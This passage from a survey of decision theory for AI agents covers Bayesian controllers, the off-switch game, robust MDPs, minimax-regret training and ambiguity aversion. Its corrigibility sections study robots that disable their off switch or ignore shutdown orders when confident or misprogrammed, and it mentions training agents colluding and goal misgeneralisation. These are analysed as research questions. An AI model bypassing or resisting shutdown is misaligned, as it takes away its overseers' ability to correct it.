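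They propose treating the models as black boxes that produce evidence. A separate controller holds probabilities over a few facts that matter to the task, updates them after each message, and chooses the next step by expected utility or by the value of information. They think it would currently take too much computation to make a language model itself fully Bayesian, with a posterior over its billions of parameters. They also point out that a model's probabilities for the next piece of text may not correspond to uncertainty about the task. A model might be almost certain to write "the tests will pass" when it is far from certain that they will. Experiments have also often found that language models do not update their predictions as Bayes' theorem requires.

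In their main example, a software assistant has to write a function. It can call an agent that writes code, another that retrieves similar examples, a checker that looks for security problems, and a program that runs the unit tests. Let Y be 1 if the candidate code passes all the tests and 0 if it fails any. The controller starts with a prior over Y, and when agent i sends message z it updates its probabilities by

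new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × pᵢ(z | y)^αᵢ

The observation model pᵢ(z | y) is the probability that agent i would send message z if the outcome were y. The exponent αᵢ is a reliability weight. When αᵢ = 1, the rule is Bayes' theorem, and a smaller exponent weakens the evidence. For example, suppose the controller gives the code a 50% chance of passing, and the checker issues a warning for 60% of failing code and 20% of passing code. After a warning, the probability of passing falls to 25% with an exponent of 1, but only to about 37% with 0.5. The controller makes another call only if the call's expected value exceeds its known cost.

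The controller can learn the observation model from past tasks by pairing each agent's messages with the test results that followed, so the designer does not have to write it by hand. A language model's stated confidence can serve as one of these messages, but Papamarkou and colleagues warn that it can be systematically too high and needs to be calibrated against real outcomes.

They also suggest a formula for the reliability weights, in which an agent's weight shrinks exponentially with its total prediction error on past tasks. This total covers only the tasks on which the controller called that agent and grows with every call, so an accurate agent that is called often can end up with a lower weight than an inaccurate one that is called rarely. An agent with an average log-loss of 0.1 has a total of 10 after 100 calls. An agent that does no better than a coin toss has an average log-loss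 of about 0.69, but its total after five calls is only about 3.5, so it receives the larger weight. Using the average error would avoid this.

In another example, the controller diagnoses a system failure that could be due to a memory leak, a race condition (an error in the timing of parallel processes) or a change in another company's software. Specialised agents read the logs or review recent code, and the controller calls in a human operator if the posterior stays too evenly spread across these hypotheses. In a third example, a router learns over many tasks which agents succeed at which kinds of request. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest Thompson sampling for this and describe it as Bayes-optimal in classical settings, which is too strong. Thompson sampling can approximate the optimal policy well when the router observes the outcome of every call, but it would undervalue a call made only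 to diagnose the problem.

The controller's probabilities are only as sound as its observation models. A controller that has learned from one kind of task may misread messages about another. Evidence from different agents may also be correlated, because they share a model, a prompt or a set of retrieved documents.

In the dry-run example, ignoring correlation can change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent does the dry run twice and the second run repeats the first, errors included. Two flags then carry no more information than one, and the probability that the script is destructive is still 2/3. An agent that treats the runs as independent puts it at 97% and declines, even though asking has the lower expected loss. An exponent of 1/2 on each result would correct the error exactly, because the two halves add up to one piece of evidence. Papamarkou and colleagues recommend exponents of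 this kind, along with regular recalibration and a readiness to escalate when confidence is fragile. The right exponent is hard to find because real messages are rarely either exact copies or fully independent.

Papamarkou and colleagues argue that even if language models themselves could be made Bayesian, as some researchers hope, a controller would still have to weigh costs and choose actions. Others think that good prompts and fixed workflows are enough. Papamarkou and colleagues concede that there is limited evidence that such systems perform worse for lack of explicit probabilities, particularly on short tasks where failures are easy to correct, but they expect explicit probabilities to matter more as tasks get longer and stakes rise. They also disagree with researchers who prefer methods that keep no posterior, such as worst-case control or learning by trial and error. They argue that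 a posterior makes it easier to weigh the cost of more evidence against its benefit, and to decide when to abstain or call a human.

Papamarkou and colleagues report no measurements and present their examples as starting points for design. They call for benchmarks that score task success together with the cost of the calls and the calibration of the controller's probabilities, and that include correlated evidence and tools whose reliability changes. A fair test would also compare the controller with a well-designed fixed workflow on the same budget, because the fixed workflow is the simpler alternative.

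### The off-switch game

A human supervisor may want to stop an agent that has not asked for advice. An agent that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to resist, since it usually cannot achieve the goal once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies whether uncertainty about the goal can give an agent a reason to leave its off switch alone.

A robot is considering an action with utility U for a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options. It can bypass the human and act at once, for instance by disabling its off switch, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed, which yields U, or switch it off, which yields 0. The robot's only aim is to maximise the human's utility.

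Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot waits and leaves the switch working, a perfectly informed and rational human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, which is 6 more than acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U. They compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The robot learns from the human's decision whether U is above or below zero, just as the database agent learns about a script from a dry run.

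The agent's incentive to defer depends on the link between the human's decision and U. If lightning or a random fault operated the switch, being switched off would carry no information about U. Waiting would then only randomise between acting and switching off, which never benefits an agent that maximises expected utility.

It also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. Suppose the probability that U is +10 rises to 0.999, and the human makes the wrong decision 1% of the time. Acting at once is worth 9.97. Waiting is worth 0.999 × 0.99 × 10 − 0.001 × 0.01 × 20, or about 9.89, which is less because the human now blocks far more good actions than bad ones. The robot therefore bypasses the human. Waiting would be better only if the human erred less than about 0.2% of the time, compared with about 46% at the original probability of 0.7.

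Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a general formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of utility U, the robot's gain from waiting is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow U. It falls when the robot has a strong opinion and expects the human to overrule it. This is sometimes the right result. In one of their examples, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

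Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that a robot produces less value when its designer tries to strengthen the incentive by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched that of the correct posterior. The researchers conclude that a robot will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

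The game also assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the robot's utility. In the example with probability 0.999, even a perfect human's decision is worth only 9.99 − 9.97 = 0.02 to the robot, so it would act alone if waiting reduced its utility by more than that. The database agent likewise acts without asking when p is below 3/91, because asking would lower its expected utility.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their model, in which the human is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs there, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both the robot's calibration and what other information it can reach.

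### When the robot has the wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot that has to learn a human's preferences from her orders. In the model, the human repeatedly orders an action, and the robot may carry it out or do something else. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the action, such as speed or safety, and only the human knows the weights. She usually orders the best action but sometimes makes mistakes.

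"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that if the robot's model is correct, a robot that acts on its posterior average of the human's preference weights does at least as well in every round as one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational. Over time, the learning robot comes to follow an order only when it is the best one. The robot that always obeys therefore does worse when the human makes mistakes, and in the long run the gap is larger when the human makes more of them.

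The result changes when the robot's list of features is wrong. Suppose the database agent considers how fast a script runs but not whether it exposes customer records. A human who keeps rejecting the fastest scripts for privacy reasons will look to the agent like someone who makes many mistakes. Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of error with ten actions and ten features. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but eventually still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

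They also propose a check for missing features, in which the robot obeys every order for an initial period and records how often it would have followed an order if that order had been the only one it had ever received. They show that a robot that estimates the weights by maximum likelihood from the orders alone, without a prior, should nearly always follow a first order if its features are right. If the recorded rate is low, some feature is probably missing, and the robot keeps obeying. With an initial period of ten orders, this robot got more reward than one without the check when features were missing, and just as much when none were.

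Another advantage of the maximum-likelihood robot is that it chooses the same actions even if it misjudges how often the human makes mistakes, whereas the Bayes-optimal robot may not. But this holds only if human errors follow the assumed pattern, in which worse choices are exponentially less likely. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) observes that people's preferences relate to their behaviour in much more complex ways than any of the standard models describe, including this one.

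Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) raises the more basic objection that people want an off switch mainly for cases where something has gone wrong with the system, and the error may be in the part that is supposed to make the robot defer.

In Carey's example, a risky action has a true value of 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and a safe alternative is worth 1. With probability 0.1, a programmer has entered the wrong sign, making the value 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot then calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about θ and still learns from the human, but the risky action looks better than the safe one for either value of θ. A shutdown order is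 therefore worth as little to the robot as the dry run is to the database agent at p = 0.001, so the robot ignores it. In 5% of cases, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, which leads to a loss of 50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the expected value of the game, which outweighs the gains from all the others.

If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can achieve an expected value of 0.9 by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it starts the risky one. But a robot that knows about this code may avoid any situation in which she can press the button. Carey finds that a large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down. If the reward only makes up for what the robot loses by shutting down, the robot accepts the button if avoiding it would leave the robot even slightly worse off, and avoids the button if that would leave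 it even slightly better off.

The check proposed by Milli and colleagues also misses some errors. Carey describes a robot whose software confuses a good action with a bad one. Because the robot records both actions under the same name, it predicts the human's choices perfectly during the initial period, but then carries out the bad action. Carey prefers to add a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify rigorously and works even if the prior and the reward function are wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, which Carey thinks is feasible but does not demonstrate.

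Carey still agrees that the off-switch game's theorems hold for a robot with a correct prior and reward function. The theorems explain why such a robot has reason to accept correction, but a designer cannot rely on them as a backup if the prior or reward function is wrong.

### Private information and later designs

Even a correctly built robot and a rational human may know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has obtained some code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two versions the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff from running the code, and not running it has a payoff of 0.

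| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The assistant bypasses a perfectly rational user when the code is old because it knows that old code can do little harm, and she does not know which code she is approving.

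If the user knows everything that the assistant knows, there is always an optimal policy in which the assistant defers, as in the original game. Garber and colleagues show that when the user knows only some of what the assistant knows, giving the user more information, or the assistant less, can surprisingly make the assistant defer less often. Some limited forms of communication can have the same effect. If the assistant could tell the user everything it had observed, she could safely make every decision, but in practice a human reviewer may not have time to read everything that an AI system has seen.

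All of these games are assistance games, in which an AI system tries to maximise a human's payoff without knowing exactly what the human wants. Such games are hard to solve at realistic sizes. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method for solving them, and reports that it helped people effectively in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This is evidence that building AI systems to be uncertain about a human's goals can be practical, though helping someone build in Minecraft is a much weaker test than accepting shutdown.

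Some recent designs do not rely on uncertainty about the human's preferences. *The Oversight Game* studies when a system should act alone and when it should call on a human whose time is limited, and does not involve learning what the human wants. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds deference into the agent's utilities, in a version of the game that Garber and colleagues defined. The agent ranks its goals lexicographically, so a lower-ranked goal matters only when options are equally good on every higher-ranked one. Keeping the off switch usable ranks above success at the task, and any first move that permanently removes future options carries a penalty. Such an agent keeps its off switch usable even when it is certain that the human is about to make a mistake, which the robot in the original game would not do.

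The agent still has to recognise which actions would disable the switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* counts the switch as working if the agent reaches a shutdown state after waiting and receiving an "off" reply. The agent needs an accurate model of its environment to judge this. If its software confuses two actions, as in Carey's example, the agent could disable the switch while calculating that it had left the switch alone.

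## The case for guarding against the worst case

The faulty robot in Carey's example ignored a shutdown order because it started from a wrong reward function, and a wrong prior can similarly cause an agent to act badly. Supporters of worst-case reasoning want a guarantee that does not depend on getting the probabilities right. In the script example, an agent that always declines never has a loss above 10. The company can rely on this without knowing how many destructive scripts are in circulation, provided the table lists the true hypothesis and gives the right losses.

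The guarantee is most useful against an opponent. An agent that starts with a uniform prior over the contractor's rate of destructive scripts asks about the first 29 and, if all are safe, runs the thirtieth without asking. A dishonest contractor who knows this can send 29 harmless scripts and then a destructive one. A Bayesian agent can add the hypothesis that the contractor is dishonest, but it then needs probabilities for the contractor's strategies, and the contractor can adapt to how the agent uses them. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an AI system manages an investment portfolio while other traders study its past behaviour and try to profit at its expense.

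Without an opponent, securing the guarantee can lead to much larger losses. For the company whose log contains 10,000 scripts, 100 of them destructive, declining every script would have led to a total loss of 100,000, compared with 30,900 for asking about every script and 10,000 for running them all.

### The minimax theorem

We can treat the agent's problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the hypothesis. If the opponent may choose at random, its strategy is a probability distribution over hypotheses, which is the same thing as a prior P. The agent chooses a policy π, also at random if it likes. Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Decision Problems*, states the minimax theorem for games of this kind. With finitely many hypotheses, observations and actions,

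min_π max_P Σₕ P(h) R(h, π) = max_P min_π Σₕ P(h) R(h, π)

On the left side, the agent commits to a policy and the opponent then picks the worst prior for it. A policy's average risk under any prior cannot exceed its largest risk, so the left side is the lowest worst-case risk that any policy can guarantee. On the right side, the opponent commits to a prior first and the agent responds with a Bayes-optimal policy. Knowing the other player's strategy never hurts, so the left side is at least as large as the right in any game. By the theorem, the two sides are equal when both players can randomise.

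As in the complete class theorem, the proof can represent each policy as a point with one coordinate for its risk under each hypothesis. Let V be the value of the left side. The region where every coordinate is below V contains no policy's point, because that policy's largest risk would then be below V. As in the earlier proof, a hyperplane separates this region from the risk set, and its weights, rescaled to add up to 1, form a prior P*. Under P*, every policy has an average risk of at least V.

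The minimax policy has a risk of at most V under every hypothesis, so its average risk under any prior is at most V. No policy averages less than V under P*, so the minimax policy averages exactly V there and is Bayes-optimal for P*. Under any other prior, the lowest attainable average risk is at most V, which makes P* a least favourable prior. With infinitely many hypotheses, a least favourable prior may not exist, and the minimax policy may be Bayes-optimal only in the limit of a sequence of priors.

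For the script without a scan, every p of at least 7/9 is least favourable, as a graph of the lowest attainable expected loss against p shows. Dimitrakakis shows that such a curve is always concave, because each action's expected loss is a straight line in p and the curve follows whichever line is lowest. The line for declining is flat and forms the top of the curve from p = 7/9 onwards.

A minimax agent thus acts like a Bayesian who believes that at least seven in nine scripts are destructive. That would be a strange belief for a company that has logged one destructive script in every hundred. Defenders of minimax can answer that the agent doesn't hold this belief, and that the prior is only a by-product of asking for a guarantee. That answer is reasonable when an opponent chooses the scripts, but it doesn't reduce the company's losses when there is no opponent.

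### Randomising to limit regret

The theorem also applies to regret, and here randomising helps. Suppose the agent runs the script with probability q and asks otherwise. Its expected regret is 3(1 − q) if the script is safe and 90q + 2(1 − q) if it is destructive. The two are equal when q = 1/91.

| Action | Regret if safe | Regret if destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 | 90 |
| Ask | 3 | 2 |
| Decline | 10 | 0 |
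| Run with probability 1/91, otherwise ask | 2.97 | 2.97 |

The least favourable prior for regret is p = 3/91, where running and asking have the same expected loss. An agent that minimises its largest regret therefore acts as if about 3.3% of scripts were destructive. This is much closer to the logged rate than the 78% or more that a minimax agent acts on.

The figure of 2.97 is an average over the agent's random draws. About once in 91 times the agent runs a script without asking, and if that script is destructive, the regret is 90. A contractor who could predict the draws would send the destructive script when the agent was about to run one without asking. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that random policies are also hard to explain to the people who have to use them, for instance when the actions are medical treatments. Lowering the largest regret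 from 3 to 2.97 hardly seems worth these drawbacks, though randomising halves the largest regret in Savage's even-money bet.

### Robust Markov decision processes

An agent that acts repeatedly may be unsure of every transition probability in its environment. *Robust Dynamic Programming* (Garud Iyengar, 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, 2005) applied worst-case reasoning to this problem. Grand-Clément traces the idea to 1973, but research on it became active only in the mid-2000s.

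In a robust Markov decision process, the designer replaces the posterior over transition functions with an uncertainty set, which contains every transition function T that the agent should guard against. The agent minimises its largest expected total loss over that set. Designers usually build the set by estimating the transition probabilities from data and including all those within some distance of the estimate.

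For an arbitrary set, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Researchers therefore usually assume rectangularity. A set is rectangular if an adversary can choose the transition probabilities out of each state without regard to its choices in other states. If U(s) is the set of choices available in state s, the agent can work with one state at a time through the robust Bellman equation:

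V(s) = min_π max_T Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [ L(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here T ranges over U(s), and the loss may depend on the next state s′. The agent can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that sets without rectangularity have no Bellman equation with this shrinking property.

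Rectangularity makes the calculation possible but can make the agent too cautious. Suppose a script has to update server A and then server B. Server A stores dates with the day first, and server B with the month first. The script uses one of these formats for both servers, so it will corrupt the dates on exactly one of them, but the agent doesn't know which. Repairing the dates has a loss of 15, and declining the whole job has a loss of 20.

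Let p be the probability that the script corrupts server A and q the probability that it corrupts server B. Since it always corrupts exactly one of them, q = 1 − p, and running the script has an expected loss of 15p + 15(1 − p) = 15 for every p. The agent should take the job. But a rectangular set lets the adversary choose p in state A and q in state B separately. With two steps and no discounting, the robust Bellman equation gives

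V(B) = max_q 15q = 15

V(A) = min{20, max_p 15p + V(B)} = min{20, 30} = 20

The agent declines because it is guarding against a script that corrupts both servers, which cannot happen.

Rectangularity also prevents an agent from using what happens in one state to learn about another. If server A is undamaged, a sensible agent infers that the script will corrupt server B and looks for a way to skip it. In the rectangular model, the agent can infer nothing about server B from what happened on server A.

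Even within one state, the usual assumptions can remove the benefit of learning. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can choose at random the first time and then use whichever action leads to the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth about 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best policy that ignores the past. But the standard results also assume that the set of models the adversary can choose from is convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members. The adversary can then make both actions lead to the reward half the time, so the agent has nothing to learn and the guaranteed value falls to 2.37.

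Some less restrictive uncertainty sets still allow calculation one state at a time. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that "r-rectangular" sets, in which a few shared factors drive the transitions of many states, allow this. These sets require extra assumptions about the rewards.

### Training by minimax regret

A designer can also use a worst-case criterion to train a system. Agents often train in a simulator whose details the designer can vary, such as the layout of a maze. Researchers call each version of the simulator a level, and each level corresponds to a hypothesis. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) match ways of choosing levels to decision rules. Domain randomisation draws levels at random, much as the principle of indifference gives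 every hypothesis the same probability. Minimax training uses an adversary that looks for the levels on which the agent does worst.

A minimax adversary soon learns to build unsolvable mazes, and the agent learns nothing from them. Dennis and colleagues replaced minimax with minimax regret. An unsolvable maze has a regret of zero, because no policy could have done better in it, so an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by building one.

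To calculate regret exactly, the trainer would have to know the best possible policy for each level. PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, estimates regret by training two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, on the same levels. The estimate is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this gap, and the protagonist learns to close it. When quicker solutions earn more reward, the adversary gains most from the easiest levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the levels get harder as the protagonist improves. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy is minimax regret if it is a best response to the adversary and antagonist, and their joint strategy is a best response to it.

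They tested the trained agents on mazes designed by hand, with 50 trials per maze for each method:

| Training method | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how well its antagonist performs. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) notes that if the antagonist stops improving, the protagonist only learns to match it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the adversary and antagonist learning to collude, since both gain from a wider gap between the antagonist's and protagonist's scores. Many later methods drop the antagonist. Prioritised level replay, for example, stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them.

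Minimax regret can also stop an agent from learning things it could learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair of T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. The reward is 1 for a correct turn and −1 for a wrong one. The agent can only guess, so its expected regret is 1 in both. Ordinary mazes have a regret of at most 0.9. The adversary picks the mazes with the highest regret, so it keeps choosing the T-shaped ones. The agent has nothing more to learn from these and hardly ever practises on the others.

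Beukman and colleagues also tested a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The agent could see the answer on some levels but not on others, and the rewards were ten times larger when the answer was hidden. Agents trained with prioritised level replay chose almost at random even when they could see the answer. In decision theory, such a policy is inadmissible, because an agent could choose the visible answer without doing worse on the other levels. It can still be a minimax-regret policy, because the least favourable prior gives no weight to the levels with visible answers. A Bayes-optimal policy is guaranteed to be admissible only if the prior gives every hypothesis a positive probability.

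Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy, ReMiDi, which first solves the minimax-regret game. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose, and plays a new game over the remaining levels. ReMiDi agents always chose the correct lever when they could see which one it was. On a simulated walking task with an ant-shaped robot, ReMiDi achieved an average return of 257, compared with −50 for prioritised level replay. The researchers designed these tasks to expose the problem, and they acknowledge that it has not mattered much in many earlier benchmarks.

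Training by minimax regret may also help against goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that should find the cheese in a maze. If the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of the training levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner misses at most 1% of the available reward on average. Training that comes within 1% of the best average could therefore produce this mouse. But in a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse's regret can be as large as the whole reward, so an adversary that maximises regret will choose more mazes of that kind.

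Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when the agent can see the whole level, any policy whose largest expected regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best average return on any mix of levels from the set. They tested the idea in three kinds of maze:

- In "Cheese in the Corner", the cheese is usually in the top-left corner.
- In "Cheese on a Dish", the cheese and a dish are usually in the same place, so the mouse may learn to look for the dish.
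- In "Keys and Chests", the mouse opens chests with keys. Training levels usually have few keys and many chests, while test levels have many keys and few chests, so the mouse may collect keys it doesn't need.

The researchers varied the share of training levels that revealed the difference between the two goals from 0.001% to 10%, with extra runs at 0% and 100%. Agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the wrong goal until this share reached about 10% in "Cheese in the Corner" and "Keys and Chests", and about 1% in "Cheese on a Dish". In "Cheese in the Corner", every regret-based method they tested already worked at 1%. ACCEL, which also makes small edits to stored levels, was the most successful. When it used exact regrets, calculated by a program that solved each maze, ACCEL was highly robust in all three environments at every share tested above 0%.

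Exact regrets are rarely available outside such simple mazes. When ACCEL had to estimate the best possible score from the highest score so far, it did worse than domain randomisation in "Keys and Chests". Agents seldom got a high score by chance on the revealing levels, so the estimates were biased. When no training level revealed the difference, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create levels that did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume the reward is correct on these rare levels, though a designer may have given little thought to the reward there.

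### Who chooses the set?

A worst-case agent needs no prior, but its designer has to choose which hypotheses it guards against. Critics argue that this choice contains the judgement about probability that a prior would make explicit. Suppose the designer adds the hypothesis that the script is an urgent security fix, with a loss of 0 for running it, 3 for asking and 200 for declining. The largest losses are now 100 for running, 12 for asking and 200 for declining, so the minimax agent switches from declining to asking. It does so even if only one script in a million is such a fix, which would raise the expected loss of declining by about 0.0002. A designer who considers the hypothesis too remote has to leave it out. That is also a judgement about probability, but cruder than a prior, because each hypothesis counts either in full or not at all.

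Dennis and colleagues encountered this problem when training a simulated hopping robot. Their minimax adversary could push on the robot's joints, and the limit on its force rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over the first 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the adversary made the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there. Minimax training therefore required a carefully chosen force limit. Minimax regret is less sensitive to hypotheses under which every action does badly, but it still depends on which hypotheses are on the list.

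One reply is to build the set from data. Grand-Clément shows that if a set has a 95% chance of containing the true transition probabilities, then the policy has at least a 95% chance of performing as well as guaranteed. Suppose the database agent has seen n scripts from the contractor, all safe, and guards against every rate of destructive scripts up to a 95% upper confidence limit, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If it decides about each script separately, it starts running scripts without asking after 90 safe ones, or after 138 with a 99% limit. The agent with a uniform prior needs 29. The designer still has to choose a confidence level, but that level has a clear meaning.

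However, this agent cannot start until someone else supplies the first few results. With no scripts on record, it has to guard against rates up to 100%, so it declines the first script and learns nothing from it.

Appel and Kosoy defend the approach differently, arguing that a set can be easier to specify than a full probability model. A household robot might have good probabilities for how objects move but only a set of possibilities for what people will do. They criticise much of the work on robust Markov decision processes for assuming that the set is a ball around an accurate simulator. Their agent considers many sets and learns which of them describe its environment. For two classes of problem, they prove that its total shortfall from the best guaranteed result grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Their method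 is not computationally efficient, and at least one of the sets must still be correct.

When there is a real opponent, the designer can often base the set of hypotheses on what the opponent can do. A company may have no idea how likely a contractor is to attack, but it can check which permissions the contractor's script has. If the script has read-only access, the company can remove the hypothesis that it deletes records, without estimating any probability. If the server allows outgoing connections, the company must still include the hypothesis that the script copies customer records to a public address.

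## Reasoning with a set of priors

A company may have too little evidence to settle on one probability but enough to rule out the extremes. Suppose it has no record of a new contractor's work, but knows that the share of destructive scripts from similar contractors ranged from 1% to 20%. Guarding against a rate of 100% would ignore that evidence, and choosing 7% would be arbitrary. The company's agent can instead keep every prior in the range, calculate each action's highest expected loss across them, and choose the action for which that loss is lowest. Economists developed this rule partly to explain how people bet.

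### Ellsberg's urn

In an example from EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person first chooses between winning $100 if the next ball drawn is red and winning $100 if it is black. They then choose between winning $100 if it is red or yellow and winning $100 if it is black or yellow. Many people pick red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second.

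No single probability distribution fits both choices, because the first suggests that red is more probable than black and the second suggests the reverse. The choices also violate the sure-thing axiom, since in each one the two options pay the same on a yellow ball. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people do not wish to follow Savage's axioms in cases like this, and that their behaviour is still deliberate and orderly. Savage had seen a related difficulty in 1957, when he wrote to the philosopher Karl Popper that he would adopt a good mathematical model of vagueness and indecision if he knew of one, but "I despair of finding one" (quoted in Hansen and Sargent, *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*).

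A credal set makes sense of the bets. Let it contain a distribution for every possible number of black balls from 0 to 60.

| Bet | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 | $66.67 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Someone who compares the lowest figures picks red in the first choice, and black or yellow in the second.

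### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), gave this rule a foundation in axioms, as Savage had done for expected utility. They showed that if an agent's preferences satisfy their axioms, there is a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that the agent ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over C. In terms of loss, the agent picks the action a with the smallest value of

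max over P in C of Σₕ P(h) L(h, a)

Gilboa and Schmeidler depart from the standard theory mainly by weakening the independence axiom. The usual axiom requires that if an agent prefers f to g, it still prefers f after mixing both with any third act at the same odds. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act has the same payoff in every state, because other acts can serve as a hedge. In the urn example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lowest expected payoff of $0, but a fair coin toss to decide between them has an expected payoff of $33.33 whatever the urn contains.

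For the script, the rule includes two earlier criteria as special cases:

| Values of p in the set | Run | Ask | Decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 only | **1** | 3.09 | 10 | Run |
| 0.01 to 0.2 | 20 | **4.8** | 10 | Ask |
| 0 to 1 | 100 | 12 | **10** | Decline |

With a single prior, the agent minimises ordinary expected loss, and with the full range of priors it follows minimax. With a range in between, it can choose differently from a Bayesian who averages over the same range. If p lies between 0.001 and 0.05, the worst expected loss is 5 for running the script and 3.45 for asking, so the agent asks. A Bayesian who spreads probability evenly over that range has an average p of 0.0255 and runs the script, because the expected loss is 2.55 for running it and 3.23 for asking.

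The set can also shrink as evidence arrives. After seeing s destructive scripts out of n, the earlier agent with a uniform prior over a contractor's rate of destructive scripts gives the next script a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of being destructive. This is as if it had already seen two other scripts, one of them destructive. An agent unsure of that starting point can let the number of destructive scripts among those imaginary two be anything from 0 to 2. Its probability for the next script then ranges from s/(n + 2) to (s + 2)/(n + 2). With no scripts on record, the range is 0 to 1 and the agent declines. After one safe script the upper end is 2/3, so it asks. It runs the next script after 59 safe ones, when the upper end falls below 3/91, while the agent with the uniform prior needed 29.

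### When evidence makes things worse

The obvious way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' theorem to each distribution in it. This can lead the agent to abandon a plan that it judged best at the start, a fault known as dynamic inconsistency.

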